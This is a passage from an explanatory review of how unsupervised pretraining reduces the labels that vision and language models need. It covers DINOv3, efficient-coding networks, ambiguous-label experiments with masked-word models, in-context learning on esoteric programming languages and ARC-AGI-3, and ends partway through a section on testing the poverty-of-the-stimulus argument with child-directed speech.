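DINOv3 trained on 1.689 billion photographs. In *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models*, Bensaid, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2026) tested how many labels a linear probe needs on a frozen, smaller version of DINOv3, averaging over eleven image collections, including pets, cars, flowers, food, aircraft and satellite pictures. They also tested PE-Core, which learned from billions of captioned pictures.

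| Labelled pictures per category | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DINOv3 | 62.0% | 71.3% | 78.9% | 83.1% | 86.2% |
| PE-Core, same size, with category names | 82.7% | 84.1% | 85.4% | 86.6% | 88.0% |
| PE-Core, larger, with category names | 87.1% | 88.2% | 89.4% | 90.3% | 91.4% |

Captions are a loose kind of label, so the best one-label result doesn't come from learning without labels. The larger PE-Core could already classify 83.8% of the pictures correctly from the category names alone, before seeing any labelled examples.

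Bensaid and colleagues work out how many pictures a name is worth. Suppose the pictures of a category scatter around a centre with variance σ², and the representation of its name misses that centre with variance τ². The best estimate of the centre from n pictures with average x̄ and a name t is then

(n x̄ + κt)/(n + κ), where κ = σ²/τ²

so the name counts as κ extra pictures. The value that worked best for PE-Core was 8. With one labelled picture, the name has 8/9 of the weight, and with 16 it has a third. This agrees with the table, where the gap between DINOv3 and the PE-Core network of the same size shrinks from 20.7 points to 1.8.

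A child who hears "tractor" for the first time gets no such help, because the word means nothing to them yet. DINOv3 is therefore the fairer comparison with a child. It needs about eight labelled pictures to come close to what PE-Core achieves with one. However, these benchmarks involve choosing among many categories at once, which is harder than most lessons a child gets.

Some information about categories is easy to find in such a network before any labels are provided. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) tested how well single numbers in the representations of DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, distinguish categories. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best number for telling primates from other things scored 0.82, about the same as in a comparable network trained with labels. The best number for vehicles scored 0.67, compared with 0.74 in the label-trained network.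 Labels seem to sharpen distinctions that the network has already partly learned.

Networks pretrained on specialised pictures similarly need fewer labels. Lautenschlager and colleagues found that a pretrained network given half the embryo labels performed nearly as well as a network trained only with labels and given all of them. *Morphology classification for galaxies in the Kilo Degree Survey* (2026) reports competitive results in sorting galaxies into five classes with about a tenth of the labels that many recent systems use, although systems with plentiful labels can be more accurate. In *Fast Rates for Semi-Supervised Learning via Data-Augmentation Graph Regularization* (2026), a frozen network reached its maximum accuracy of about 90% on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, with about 2,000 of the 50,000 labels.

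In *The Last Remote Sensing Model Built by Humans?* (2026), AI agents built models for six tasks that use satellite and aerial images. The agents' models trained with 0.2% to 4.3% of the labels achieved 69% to 100% of the score of those trained with all the labels. The agents could change the whole design, so these figures don't isolate the effect of pretraining.

*Revisiting semi-supervised learning in the era of foundation models* (2025) found that pretrained networks still improve when given unlabelled pictures from the new task. The best method combined several pretrained networks' predictions of the missing labels and trained on the result.

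### The same pictures with and without an unsupervised stage

In most of these comparisons, the pretrained network was trained on more pictures or has a different architecture. *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy* (Passi, Robinson and Bonner, May 2026) removed these differences. They tested an old idea about the brain called efficient coding. In their version, the visual system devotes most of its resources to the features that vary most in natural scenes.

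Their network has 11 layers. Each layer first applies nine fixed filters, eight for edges at different angles and one for coarse structure. It then compresses the results into a smaller set of weighted sums, and only these weights change with learning. The unsupervised stage sets them one layer at a time:

1. Run the photographs through the layer's fixed filters and average each response over the picture.
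2. Calculate how the responses vary together from one photograph to the next.
3. Find the combinations that vary most, by principal component analysis, and use them as the layer's weights.
4. Pass the compressed result to the next layer and repeat.

This method uses no labels, no prediction task, and no backpropagation. If photographs vary a lot in how striped they are but little in the exact shade of the sky, the network keeps the stripes and drops the shade. As theory predicts, it would also drop a feature that barely varies, even if that feature determines the label.

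The main experiment used 10, 20, 50 or 100 categories, with 10, 20, 50 or 100 labelled pictures of each. One network started from random weights. The other had the same architecture but started from the weights of the unsupervised stage, which had used exactly the same pictures. Both then went through the same supervised training. The pretrained network was more accurate in every condition, with a pronounced advantage when there were few categories and a much smaller one when there were many. (Passi and colleagues show the accuracies by number of labels as curves and do not list the values.)

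This result is important because it concerns total data efficiency as well as label efficiency. Both networks saw the same pictures, all of them labeled, so the pretrained network got more out of the same data. The CPC network of Hénaff and colleagues did too, reaching 83.4% with all the ImageNet photographs and their labels, compared with 80.2% for the network without pretraining. There was no such benefit in the embryo experiments when every image had a label, but those experiments used many more images of each class, and the advantage in the efficient-coding study is greatest when data are limited.

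Passi and colleagues tested whether the gain came from learning about images or only from a better starting point for training, as it may have in deep belief networks. They shuffled the weights from the unsupervised stage, which keeps their overall sizes but destroys their pattern. The network then learned about as slowly as one with random weights, so the pattern mattered. They also froze the first five layers after the unsupervised stage and trained only the rest with labels. Accuracy fell only slightly, whereas freezing five layers with random weights caused a major drop.

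People could recognise the features too. In one test, participants saw a group of pictures that activated one unit of the network either strongly or very little, and had to match it to one of two other groups. They chose correctly 87% of the time for a network that had learned from 10,000 unlabelled pictures, 68% for an untrained network and 96% for one trained on a million labelled pictures. A person seeing one picture per second would see 10,000 in less than three hours.

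Passi and colleagues also report that pretrained networks need fewer training samples to reach a given accuracy, even counting the samples from the unsupervised stage. They count a picture again each time it is used in training, so this result measures the speed of training more than the amount of data. The network also has built-in edge filters learned from ImageNet photographs, so the study doesn't show that a network without them could learn as quickly from what a child sees.

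### Other explanations for the gains

Hand-picked augmentations may account for some of the gains. Hénaff and colleagues measured their effect while improving CPC, raising the accuracy of a linear probe trained on all the labels from 48.7% to 71.5%. Randomly removing two of the three colour channels from each patch added 3 points, and further distortions, such as rotation, shearing and colour changes, added 4.5. Together these changes made up about a third of the improvement. Most of the rest came from larger networks, larger patches and more directions of prediction.

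Augmentations cannot explain the whole advantage with few labels, because the comparison network also trained with them and still reached only 23.1% with 1% of the labels. That network could apply them only to its 13 labelled photographs per category, while CPC could apply them to every photograph, labelled or not.

Alkin and colleagues found that some popular augmentations can reduce accuracy. When they left out colour changes and blur during the joint-embedding stage, accuracy rose from 61.7% to 63.4% with one label, but fell from 81.0% to 80.5% in a test that used all the labels. Their method could learn which differences to ignore by comparing similar photographs. It still used crops, so this doesn't show that a network can do without augmentations.

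The unlabelled photographs are another source of human help. Lao (2026) argues in *Position* that when an object is in the middle of a picture, a photographer chose to put it there, and often a second person chose to include the picture in a collection. A web search for "tiger" mostly returns whole animals in standard poses, and most of the cups in a search for "cup" have their handles on the right. Two crops of such a picture usually show the same thing, so matching them makes sense. In a picture of a crowded street, one crop may show a dog and the other a bus. Lao reports that DINO models become more accurate on ImageNet when pictures of single objects are added, but less accurate when the added pictures are more general.

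Siméoni and colleagues measured how much the choice of pictures matters. They started with about 17 billion pictures from public Instagram posts. They built the final mixture by balancing the subjects, adding pictures that resembled those in existing research collections, and including some of those collections directly. One training step in ten used only ImageNet photographs. They then compared this mixture with the raw pictures in a shortened training run.

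| Test | Raw pictures | Selected mixture |
|---|---:|---:|
| ImageNet, linear probe | 84.8% | 87.2% |
| ObjectNet (everyday objects) | 70.3% | 72.8% |
| iNaturalist 2021 (species) | 70.1% | 87.0% |
| Finding pictures of the same Paris landmark | 63.3 | 85.9 |

Selecting the training pictures made little difference for recognizing common objects but a large difference for species and landmarks. Training on raw pictures gave high scores on common objects, so careful selection isn't essential for that task. The researchers hadn't sorted these pictures, but people had framed nearly all of them and chosen to post them. Training on infants' video, where nobody frames the view, is a better test of whether selection is needed.

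Researchers also use labels that don't appear in the label count. Hénaff and colleagues chose their network's design by its accuracy with all the ImageNet labels, then tested it with 1% of them. *Growing to See* (2026) follows a common procedure in which researchers train seven linear probes with different settings and report the one that does best on the labelled test pictures.

Using extra labels to choose settings probably matters little for the final classifier. When Bensaid and colleagues chose its two settings with only as many extra labelled pictures per category as they had used for training, no average changed by more than 0.3 points. It is harder to tell how much the underlying networks benefited from labels, because researchers have long used accuracy on ImageNet to decide which training methods to keep. *Making Euclid VIS Imaging AI-Ready* (2026), a study of galaxy images from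 a space telescope, is stricter about the classifier and counts every label used to choose between versions toward its label budget of 1%, 5% or 10%.

### Drawings, damaged pictures and strange angles

Accuracy on familiar kinds of pictures can't show whether a network has learned the stripes rule or the grass rule. Siméoni and colleagues trained linear probes on ordinary ImageNet photographs and tested them on other kinds of pictures. The table's results for a very large network trained on billions of labelled pictures come from a slightly different procedure.

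| Network | Ordinary photographs | Art and other renditions | Deliberately hard photographs | ObjectNet | Error on damaged pictures |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ViT-22B (labels) | 89.5% | 94.3% | 83.8% | 74.3% | not given |
| PE-Core (captions) | 89.3% | 92.2% | 89.0% | 80.2% | 22.7 |
| DINOv3 (no labels) | 88.4% | 91.1% | 86.9% | 79.0% | 19.6 |
| DINOv2 (no labels) | 87.3% | 81.1% | 81.7% | 66.4% | 24.1 |
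| Franca (no labels) | 84.8% | 67.6% | 56.5% | 54.5% | 40.0 |

DINOv3 is the most robust to damage such as blur and noise. It also does better than the label-trained network on hard photographs and on ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects at odd angles and in unusual places, but it does worse on renditions. So training without labels can produce representations at least as robust as those produced by training with labels.

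Training without labels doesn't guarantee this, though. Franca was also trained without labels, and its accuracy is within four points of DINOv3's on ordinary photographs but 24.5 points lower on ObjectNet. The absence of labels can't explain that difference, and the size of the network and the choice of pictures are obvious candidates. Of these tests, ObjectNet comes closest to testing a change of background, but it also changes the viewpoint and the object's position, so a low score doesn't show that a network relied on the background.

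The representation that works best with one label per category isn't always the most robust. Alkin and colleagues fine-tuned data2vec 2.0 and a joint-embedding network called Mugs with all the ImageNet labels. Data2vec 2.0 scored 86.6% on ordinary photographs and averaged 60.2% on a set of robustness tests, while Mugs scored 85.2% and 46.4%. With one label per category, Mugs did better, scoring 52.9% to data2vec 2.0's 24.1%. Data2vec 2.0 with the added joint-embedding stage did well both with one label per category and on the robustness tests, so the two goals don't have to conflict.

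Bensaid and colleagues tested robustness with only 16 labelled images per category. The larger PE-Core scored 84.7% on ordinary ImageNet photographs and averaged 82.8% on four altered or harder collections. Combining its representation with DINOv3's unsupervised one raised the ImageNet score to 84.8% but lowered the average on the other collections to 81.8%. Adding DINOv3 to the smaller PE-Core improved all the scores.

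Images from a new field can differ more from the pretraining images than damaged pictures do. Lautenschlager and colleagues also pretrained a network on ImageNet photographs without labels, then fine-tuned it with 5% of the embryo labels. It reached 58.8%, which means that pretraining on ImageNet gave roughly half the benefit of pretraining on the embryo images, presumably because edges and textures are useful for recognizing both kinds of image.

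### Shortcuts that survive pretraining

A network can learn shortcuts before it sees any labels. CPC is meant to make a network represent objects, but Hénaff and colleagues point out that the network could match patches using easier clues, such as a straight line that continues from one patch into the next or the faint coloured fringes left by camera lenses. Using these clues requires no knowledge of what the picture shows. Distorting each patch separately hides them, which is one reason the augmentations helped.

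They suspect that their larger networks also learned a stranger shortcut. Batch normalisation, a standard technique, rescales the numbers for each patch using the average over many patches. This leaks a little information about the hidden patches into the visible ones, which a network can use to solve the prediction task. They suspect this because batch normalisation made later object recognition worse. Replacing it with a method that doesn't mix patches raised accuracy by 2 points.

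Researchers could remove these clues because they knew that lens fringes were irrelevant. Other clues are harder to remove. The embryo network, for example, had sorted its images mainly by microscope. If a biologist labelled five deformed embryos from one microscope and five healthy ones from another, a classifier trained on this representation would probably learn to tell the microscopes apart.

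None of the four training methods would prevent this. The microscope affects every part of an image, so a network can use those effects to predict one patch from another or to match two crops, and it needs to represent them to fill in missing pixels. Dry grass behind every zebra would have the same effect.

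## What pretrained language models infer from a few examples

If every labelled zebra stands in dry grass, the labels don't show whether stripes or grass matters. Researchers can create the same ambiguity in text by choosing labelled sentences that fit two rules equally well, then testing a network on sentences where the rules give different answers. If an otherwise identical network without pretraining follows a different rule after training on the same labels, pretraining must be the cause.

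### Predicting missing words

The usual form of generative pretraining for text is next-word prediction. The network reads a text from the beginning and at each point gives a probability to every word that could come next. Its loss is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the actual next word. The loss is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and only 0.01 when p is 0.99. In masked-word prediction, the network instead fills in hidden words from the words on both sides.

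Good predictions require several kinds of knowledge. To prefer *are* to *is* in *The zebras near the lion ___ hungry*, a network has to match the verb to *zebras* rather than to the closer noun, *lion*. In an article about a safari, *we photographed a* is more likely to continue with *leopard* than with *receipt*, so keeping track of the topic helps. And a network can continue *wild zebras live in* more easily if it has stored the fact that wild zebras live in Africa.

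But the pressure to learn syntax can be weak. If a misleading noun comes between subject and verb in one sentence out of a hundred, a network that always matches the verb to the nearest noun gets the other 99 right. Learning the real rule would then lower its loss only slightly.

In 2018, Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder's ULMFiT showed that a network pretrained on next-word prediction could learn to classify texts from far fewer labels than one trained from scratch. Two years later, OpenAI's GPT-3 could often perform a task without fine-tuning. Users put a few worked examples in the prompt, and the model continued the pattern with its weights unchanged. Both results showed that pretraining reduces the need for labels, but not which rule a model adopts when its examples fit several.

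### Labels that fit two rules

In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained networks to sort sentences into two classes. In a simplified version of one task, *The zebra that slept was limping* belongs to class 1 and *A zebra that was sleeping limped* to class 2. A network could learn the linguistic rule that class 1 sentences have a main verb ending in *-ing*, or the surface rule that they contain the word *the*. Both rules fit all the training sentences, but the linguistic rule puts *A zebra that slept was limping* in class 1, while the surface rule puts it in class 2.

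The researchers paired each of four linguistic features with each of five surface features, such as sentence length or the use of title case, to make 20 tasks. They pretrained three networks at each of four data sizes, from 1 million to 1 billion words of text from Wikipedia and books. They also tested RoBERTa, a published masked-word network of the same kind pretrained on about 30 billion words.

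They first checked that the networks could learn each feature from unambiguous labels. Most could, even after pretraining on only a million words, although those pretrained on less than 100 million words did poorly on two of the four linguistic features. But the networks pretrained on up to a billion words mostly followed the surface rule when the labels were ambiguous. Only RoBERTa often followed the linguistic rule, and it still followed the surface rule much of the time.

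To measure how strong these preferences were, Warstadt and colleagues replaced 10, 30 or 100 of the 10,000 training sentences with ones that fit only the linguistic rule.

| Words of pretraining text | Deciding sentences needed before the linguistic rule began to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | More than 100 |
| 10 million | Between 30 and 100 |
| 100 million | Between 30 and 100 |
| 1 billion | Between 10 and 30 |
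| About 30 billion | Often none |

Pretraining therefore reduced the number of informative labels the networks needed. The reduction was small relative to the extra data used, since going from 10 million words to a billion saved at most 90 labelled sentences.

The experiment also shows that a representation can contain the right feature without the learner using it. In the earlier zebra example, both stripes and grass were available, and the learner's answer changed only when we doubled the number representing stripes. Pretraining may likewise make linguistic features available first and only much later make them prominent enough to outweigh competing features.

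The preference for linguistic features also depended on the competing feature. Most of the networks ignored sentence length even without deciding sentences, but they relied on capitalisation much more than on the linguistic features. Only RoBERTa usually ignored the word *the* without deciding sentences, even when the word predicted the label perfectly. RoBERTa was also trained on news and web pages, so the amount of text may not be the only reason it did better.

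### Forming questions

*Coloring the Blank Slate* (Mueller, Frank and colleagues, 2022) tested whether networks learn the word-order rule or the hierarchical rule for English questions. In half of the 100,000 training examples, the network only had to repeat a statement, and some of these statements had a relative clause in the subject, like *The zebra that is limping is hungry*. In the other half, it had to turn a statement into a question, but the first auxiliary was always the main clause's auxiliary, so both rules gave the same answer. Even a million more examples of the same kind would not have favoured either rule.

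The researchers then tested the networks on 10,000 statements in which the main auxiliary was the second of two. They ran a similar test with passives, where the hierarchical rule moves the object to the front and the word-order rule moves the second noun. The table shows how often each network moved the right word in English.

| Network | Questions | Passives |
|---|---:|---:|
| Small recurrent network, no pretraining | 11% | 5% |
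| Small transformer, no pretraining | 7% | 4% |
| T5, pretrained | 87% | 100% |
| mT5, pretrained on many languages | 99% | 100% |
| BART, pretrained | 96% | 100% |
| mBART, pretrained on many languages | 59% | 80% |
| mT5 with random weights, best result | 50% | 25% |

The small networks formed ordinary questions almost perfectly, and when they failed on the new ones, they nearly always used the word-order rule. The pretrained networks mostly used the hierarchical rule, but they were also much larger, so the important comparison is in the last row. With random weights instead of pretrained ones, mT5 never got the right auxiliary more than half the time, the rate expected from picking one of the two at random, so its design alone did not supply the hierarchical bias.

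Mueller and colleagues trained mT5 to form questions in English but only to repeat sentences in German, then asked it to form German questions. It nearly always put the right auxiliary at the front but almost never deleted it from its original position. Children produce questions of the same form, such as *Is the man who is hungry is ordering dinner?* In German passives, mT5 moved the right noun but otherwise followed the English steps, even inserting the English words *was* and *by*. It had learned steps that depend on phrase structure, but it applied them even where they were wrong.

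To check whether mT5's pretraining text contained the answer, the researchers searched 118 million of its English sentences for statements next to their matching questions. They found 13 such pairs with two auxiliaries, all of which fitted the word-order rule. Based on how often these pairs and subjects with relative clauses occurred, they estimated that the whole English part of the training text contained about two pairs that contradicted the rule.

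This makes memorised transformations an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out direct evidence. Pullum and Scholz counted a question like *Is the zebra that is limping hungry?* as direct evidence even if the corresponding statement never appears beside it. Mueller and colleagues estimate that mT5 was trained on about 3.8 billion English sentences. If one in a hundred was a question, and questions like this were as rare among them as in the speech to Adam, the training data still included about 17,000 of them. The experiment shows that a network can acquire a hierarchical bias from unlabelled text, but not whether indirect evidence would have been enough.

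### The amount of text, the kind of text and the design

Mueller and Linzen (2023), in *How to Plant Trees in LMs*, found that the kind of text matters as much as the amount. They pretrained the same small version of T5 on different texts and then gave it the ambiguous question task. The model needed about a billion words of Wikipedia to move the right auxiliary more than half the time, whereas about 100 million words of web text or Simple English Wikipedia, or 5 million words of speech to children, was enough.

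More text did not always help. The network produced the right auxiliary 46% of the time after training on 10 million words of Wikipedia, but only 27% after 100 million. Adding child-directed speech to the 100 million words did not improve the result, although 5 million words of that speech alone had given 73%. Mueller and Linzen suggest that the two styles may be too different for a network to generalise consistently when trained on both together. They propose training on simple language first, so that the network acquires the bias before it is trained on harder texts.

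A network's design also affects how much pretraining helps. In a comparison of published T5 networks, all trained on about 34 billion words, adding layers improved the questions they formed much more than adding a similar number of weights by widening the layers. This may be because each layer can combine the phrases found by the previous one, so a deeper network can handle more levels of phrases within phrases.

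A suitable design can supply the bias without pretraining. In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (2020), the only networks without pretraining that reliably chose hierarchical rules were built around tree structures and received the correct phrase structure of every sentence. The networks in *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (2025) received much less help. They had a stack, a memory that returns the most recently stored item first, which suits phrases nested inside other phrases. Some of these networks clearly preferred the hierarchical rule for questions after training on the words alone. A nativist could reasonably point out that such a memory might also be innate in the brain.

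*Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether pretraining teaches networks a general expectation that sentences have phrase structure by switching languages halfway through training. The researchers first trained small networks on 50 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of one language, with or without sentences that favour a hierarchical rule for matching verbs to subjects. They then trained the networks on 50 million tokens of English from which they had removed such sentences. Finally, they measured how often the networks scored correct sentences like *The zebras near the lion run* above versions with the wrong verb form, where guessing gives 50%.

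| First language | Without evidence for the hierarchical rule | With evidence |
|---|---:|---:|
| English | 56.0% | 61.5% |
| German | 52.8% | 54.5% |
| Russian | 51.1% | 52.1% |
| Japanese | 51.2% | 51.8% |

Evidence from another language helped very little, and on a smaller set of natural sentences, the German evidence lowered accuracy. In another test, both stages used English, but the researchers gave every token a different code number in the second stage, as if it were a new language with no words in common. The benefit disappeared, so what these networks learned about hierarchy was apparently tied to particular words. The networks were small, and larger ones might form a more general expectation, but a child born expecting hierarchical rules would not need the same words to apply that expectation.

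### In-context learning as guessing the task

In-context learning means picking up a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to the model's weights. A common explanation is that the examples don't teach the model the task from nothing. They indicate which of the tasks it met in pretraining is meant. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) describes this as Bayesian inference over concepts c that the model learned in pretraining:

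P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | c, prompt) × P(c | prompt)

The sum runs over all concepts. The probability of a concept given the prompt, P(c | prompt), is proportional to the concept's prior probability times the probability of the prompt under that concept.

Suppose a prompt contains *lion → lions* and *zebra → zebras*, and then *mouse →*. The task could be to give the plural, to add an *s*, or just to name a related word. Let the probabilities from pretraining be 9% for plurals, 1% for adding an *s* and 90% for related words. The first two tasks always produce the examples shown, while someone naming related words would choose the form with an *s* one time in twenty. Bayes' rule then gives:

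| Examples seen | Plural | Add an *s* | Related word |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 9% | 1% | 90% |
| 1 | 62% | 7% | 31% |
| 2 | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| 3 | 90% | 10% | 0.1% |

Two examples are nearly enough to rule out the vague task. But adding more regular plurals can't change the nine-to-one odds favoring *mice* over *mouses*, because the two remaining rules fit regular plurals equally well. These odds come entirely from pretraining, as did mT5's preference for hierarchical questions. A single example such as *goose → gooses* would change the answer to *mouses*.

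The model need not do this calculation explicitly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the inference "amortized", meaning that the model learns it once, during pretraining, and reuses it for each prompt. A model trained on many tasks can also learn how much weight to give the examples, which matters when some of them contain errors.

The clearest support comes from artificial tasks for which researchers can calculate the best possible answer. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) describes a transformer trained on 12.8 million prompts, where the relation between inputs and outputs could differ from prompt to prompt. After three or four examples, its predictions were almost indistinguishable from the Bayesian predictions. The rule researchers recovered from its outputs also closely matched the Bayesian rule.

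For a real language model, nobody has a list of the possible tasks or their probabilities. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) describes our ignorance of this hidden variable as a major challenge. This ignorance also makes the explanation hard to refute, because if a model succeeds at a strange task, a defender can always suppose that pretraining contained something similar. The explanation is more useful when it predicts that a few examples should help much less if the task is unlike anything in the model's pretraining data.

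### Unfamiliar programming languages

In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) tested this prediction with programming languages invented as jokes or puzzles. Brainfuck has only eight commands, which act on a row of memory cells. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning. The researchers gave five leading models the full documentation of each language and 80 problems, ranging from adding two numbers to classical algorithms.

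The best models solved all 80 problems in Python or JavaScript. In the invented languages they solved between 0% and 11%, even when they could run their programs and correct them up to five times. Three solved examples in the prompt raised average accuracy by less than one percentage point. *EsoLang-Bench* concludes, in a conference abstract, that in-context learning mainly activates what a model has already learned.

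In an earlier study that Sharma and Chopra describe, examples in the prompt raised accuracy in Pyth, a language derived from Python, from 16.7% to 30.8%, presumably because the models could treat Pyth as a variant of something familiar. But familiarity isn't the only factor, because some languages are easier to use than others. Models did better in Befunge-98, which has 86 public projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, than in Brainfuck, which has 2,028.

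The failure also depended on how the models had to work. *The Metaprogramming Reflex* (2026) reports a later test in which models worked as agents with tools. GPT-5.4, which had previously solved at most 11.2% of the problems in any of the languages, now solved 99.7% across four of them. Kimi K2.5 solved 11.3%. Metaprogramming means writing programs that write other programs, so a successful agent may have written most of each solution in a familiar language and had a program translate it. That would use old knowledge to avoid much of the new language.

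### Rare and invented human languages

Translation allows a similar test, because a prompt can contain a grammar, a word list or sample sentences of a language that appears rarely, if ever, in the model's training data. *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (2026) tested models on translating between artificial languages, with the complete grammar in the prompt. Accuracy fell markedly as the grammars grew and the sentences got longer. The most common errors were choosing the wrong word from the vocabulary, making up new words and leaving words untranslated. Identifying the task is therefore not enough for a model to perform it reliably.

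Adding more examples to a prompt helps only up to a point. *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (2026) used prompts of up to a million tokens for Javanese and Sundanese, two Indonesian languages with little text for training. Gains in translation quality soon levelled off and could reverse near the maximum length. Some prompts with text in a single language worked about as well as prompts with translated pairs. Since only the pairs are labelled, unlabelled data can sometimes replace labels in a prompt as well as in pretraining.

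Training can also make models better at using such material. *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (2026) rewarded models for good translations that used a grammar in the prompt. These models improved on languages that were not part of this training, while models trained to imitate correct translations became too specialised in the training languages. The improvement on new languages would be surprising if learning from a prompt only meant recognising old tasks, although the models needed extra training to acquire this skill.

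### Games without instructions

The most striking recent successes have come on abstract puzzles and games. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of simple games with no stated rules or goal, so a player has to find out by trial what each action does and what counts as winning. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 99.9% in September 2026 on games that were not fully public. In a run at its highest reasoning setting, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels and about half as many on average. According to ARC Prize's *Results*, its successor GPT-6.2 had reached 100% by November. GPT-6.2 also scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, where each puzzle gives a few examples of a change to a coloured grid and asks for the same change to a new grid.

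These scores depended on what the model could remember. Astra reached only 62.7% when all it could keep between steps was its own written notes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect in an older model, which did much better when it could keep its earlier reasoning. A low score on such a test can therefore result from the set-up and be weak evidence of how well the model learns.

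*DiG-bench* (2026) introduced five comparable games that don't rely on spatial puzzles. Gemini 3.1 Pro needed a median of 24 steps per level, and people needed 23. The comparison is rough because there are only five games, but like the Astra results, it suggests that a model can learn a new game from about as little *experience of that game* as a person needs.

This rules out the narrowest version of the inference account, in which a model can only select a complete task it has seen before. A broader version is still possible, because a new game can combine familiar parts such as walls, keys and moving enemies. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) describes how expectations from video games help a model play with few actions when they fit the game. When they are wrong, the model can keep interpreting new evidence as confirming its mistake. People in the study by Dubey and colleagues also relied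 on such expectations.

Systems can also solve such puzzles by training on an individual puzzle while trying to solve it. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) describes systems of this kind that can outperform pretrained models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best open system in the 2026 ARC Prize competition scored 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. Some of what looks like inference from a few examples may therefore come from doing more computation on those examples.

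### What a new skill costs

Dwarkesh Patel's *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026) argues that models still need many examples to learn each further skill, though they should need few if pretraining has made them good learners. For each professional skill, AI companies pay at least hundreds of experts to produce example answers, write marking criteria and explain their reasoning. Advertised jobs include turning old documents into polished Word files and writing realistic securities filings. Models then practise each task hundreds or thousands of times, while a student might do a textbook problem once or twice.

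Patel writes that even if we excuse all of pretraining as a replacement for evolution, a pretrained model, unlike an educated person, needs 100 professors to learn a new programming language. The professors' answers are labels, so this directly challenges the claim that pretraining makes models label-efficient. The argument is separate from his comparison of the text that models read in training with what people hear and see in a lifetime.

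People on the other side point to models that read the documentation of an unfamiliar software interface once and then use it correctly. *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap 1* attributes fast learning largely to the representations a learner starts with. In a reply to Patel, C. O'Neill accepts that the sample efficiency gap is real but thinks it measures "the wrong loop". O'Neill argues that the relevant measure is how quickly the finished model learns, because everything it later does draws on the same training.

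Patel's own example has not held up well. GPT-5.4 solved nearly all the problems in four obscure programming languages without professors, using only documentation and tools. But these languages are small, and a program either passes its tests or fails them, so an agent can find its own mistakes. A model drafting a securities filing gets such feedback only from someone who knows the work. Models may therefore learn the rules of a new activity quickly, as a person can learn the rules of chess in an afternoon, but still need experts, mainly for judgement that documentation doesn't contain.

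The number of experts that companies hire is also weak evidence about the number a model needs. A company that sells a model to thousands of law firms wants it to handle rare cases, and may gladly pay for the last few points of accuracy. Patel reports no test of how much teaching a skill takes. Such a test would have to give one fixed model lessons from one, ten and a hundred experts in something absent from its training, and compare the results with those of people taught the same way.

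The successes of the newest models are hard to credit to unlabelled data alone. By the time a model learns a strange game in a few dozen moves, it has usually been trained on expert answers and rewards for many other tasks, as well as pretrained. Like Rule and Riesenhuber's network, it may need few new labels partly because it has already had so many others. The older experiments with ambiguous sentences show less impressive learning, but they are better evidence about pretraining, because the networks had been trained only on unlabelled text before the researchers gave them the ambiguous labels.

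## Testing the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument on language models

Large pretrained networks such as T5 and mT5 mostly formed questions by the hierarchical rule, but they were trained on billions of words, whereas a child hears roughly 10 to 50 million by the age of five. The poverty-of-the-stimulus argument is about what a learner can get from the smaller amount. Linguists once had to count the sentences that distinguish the hierarchical rule from its alternatives and argue about whether a few hundred were enough. They can now train a network on a child-sized text and see which rule it learns. If a network with no bias towards the hierarchical rule learns it anyway, the text must contain enough evidence. A failure is harder to interpret, because either the text lacks the evidence or the network can't use it.

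### The minimal-pair method

A language model gives probabilities to words and doesn't label sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. Researchers therefore test it with minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ as little as possible, only one of them grammatical. The model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, where the probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words. For example, *The zebras near the lion run* and *The zebras near the lion runs* differ only in the verb. If the network gives *run* a probability of 0.02 and *runs* 0.005, the grammatical sentence is four times as probable and the network gets the pair right. Guessing would get 50% of pairs right on average.

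The comparison is necessary because a sentence's probability depends on much besides grammar. Lan, Chemla and Katzir point out in *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus* that *splat* is a grammatical but very unlikely way to continue *John would like to eat a freshly made*. Two sentences with nearly the same words and meaning share most of these other influences. A network can still get a pair right for a reason other than grammar, such as *run* being more common than *runs*, so researchers write hundreds of pairs with different words. The method is also lenient, since a person can usually tell that a sentence is wrong without seeing a correct version.

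### Questions learned from speech to children

Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues (2023), in *How poor is the stimulus?*, trained networks on what adults in North America said to children. They used 90% of the 9.6 million words in their transcripts for training, which is near the lower end of what American children hear by the age of three. They trained ten transformers and ten LSTMs, an older design that reads one word at a time and keeps a running summary. Both kinds of network predicted the next word well, and most of the networks scored above 90% on many ordinary minimal pairs.

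For questions, the researchers offered six versions instead of two. From the statement *The zebra that has eaten can hide*, one can move either the first auxiliary or the main one to the front, and then delete the first, the main one or neither from its old place. The main possibilities look like this:

- *Can the zebra that has eaten hide?* (correct)
- *Can the zebra that has eaten can hide?* (right auxiliary, but not deleted)
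- *Has the zebra that eaten can hide?* (the word-order rule)
- *Has the zebra that has eaten hide?* (first auxiliary moved, main one deleted)

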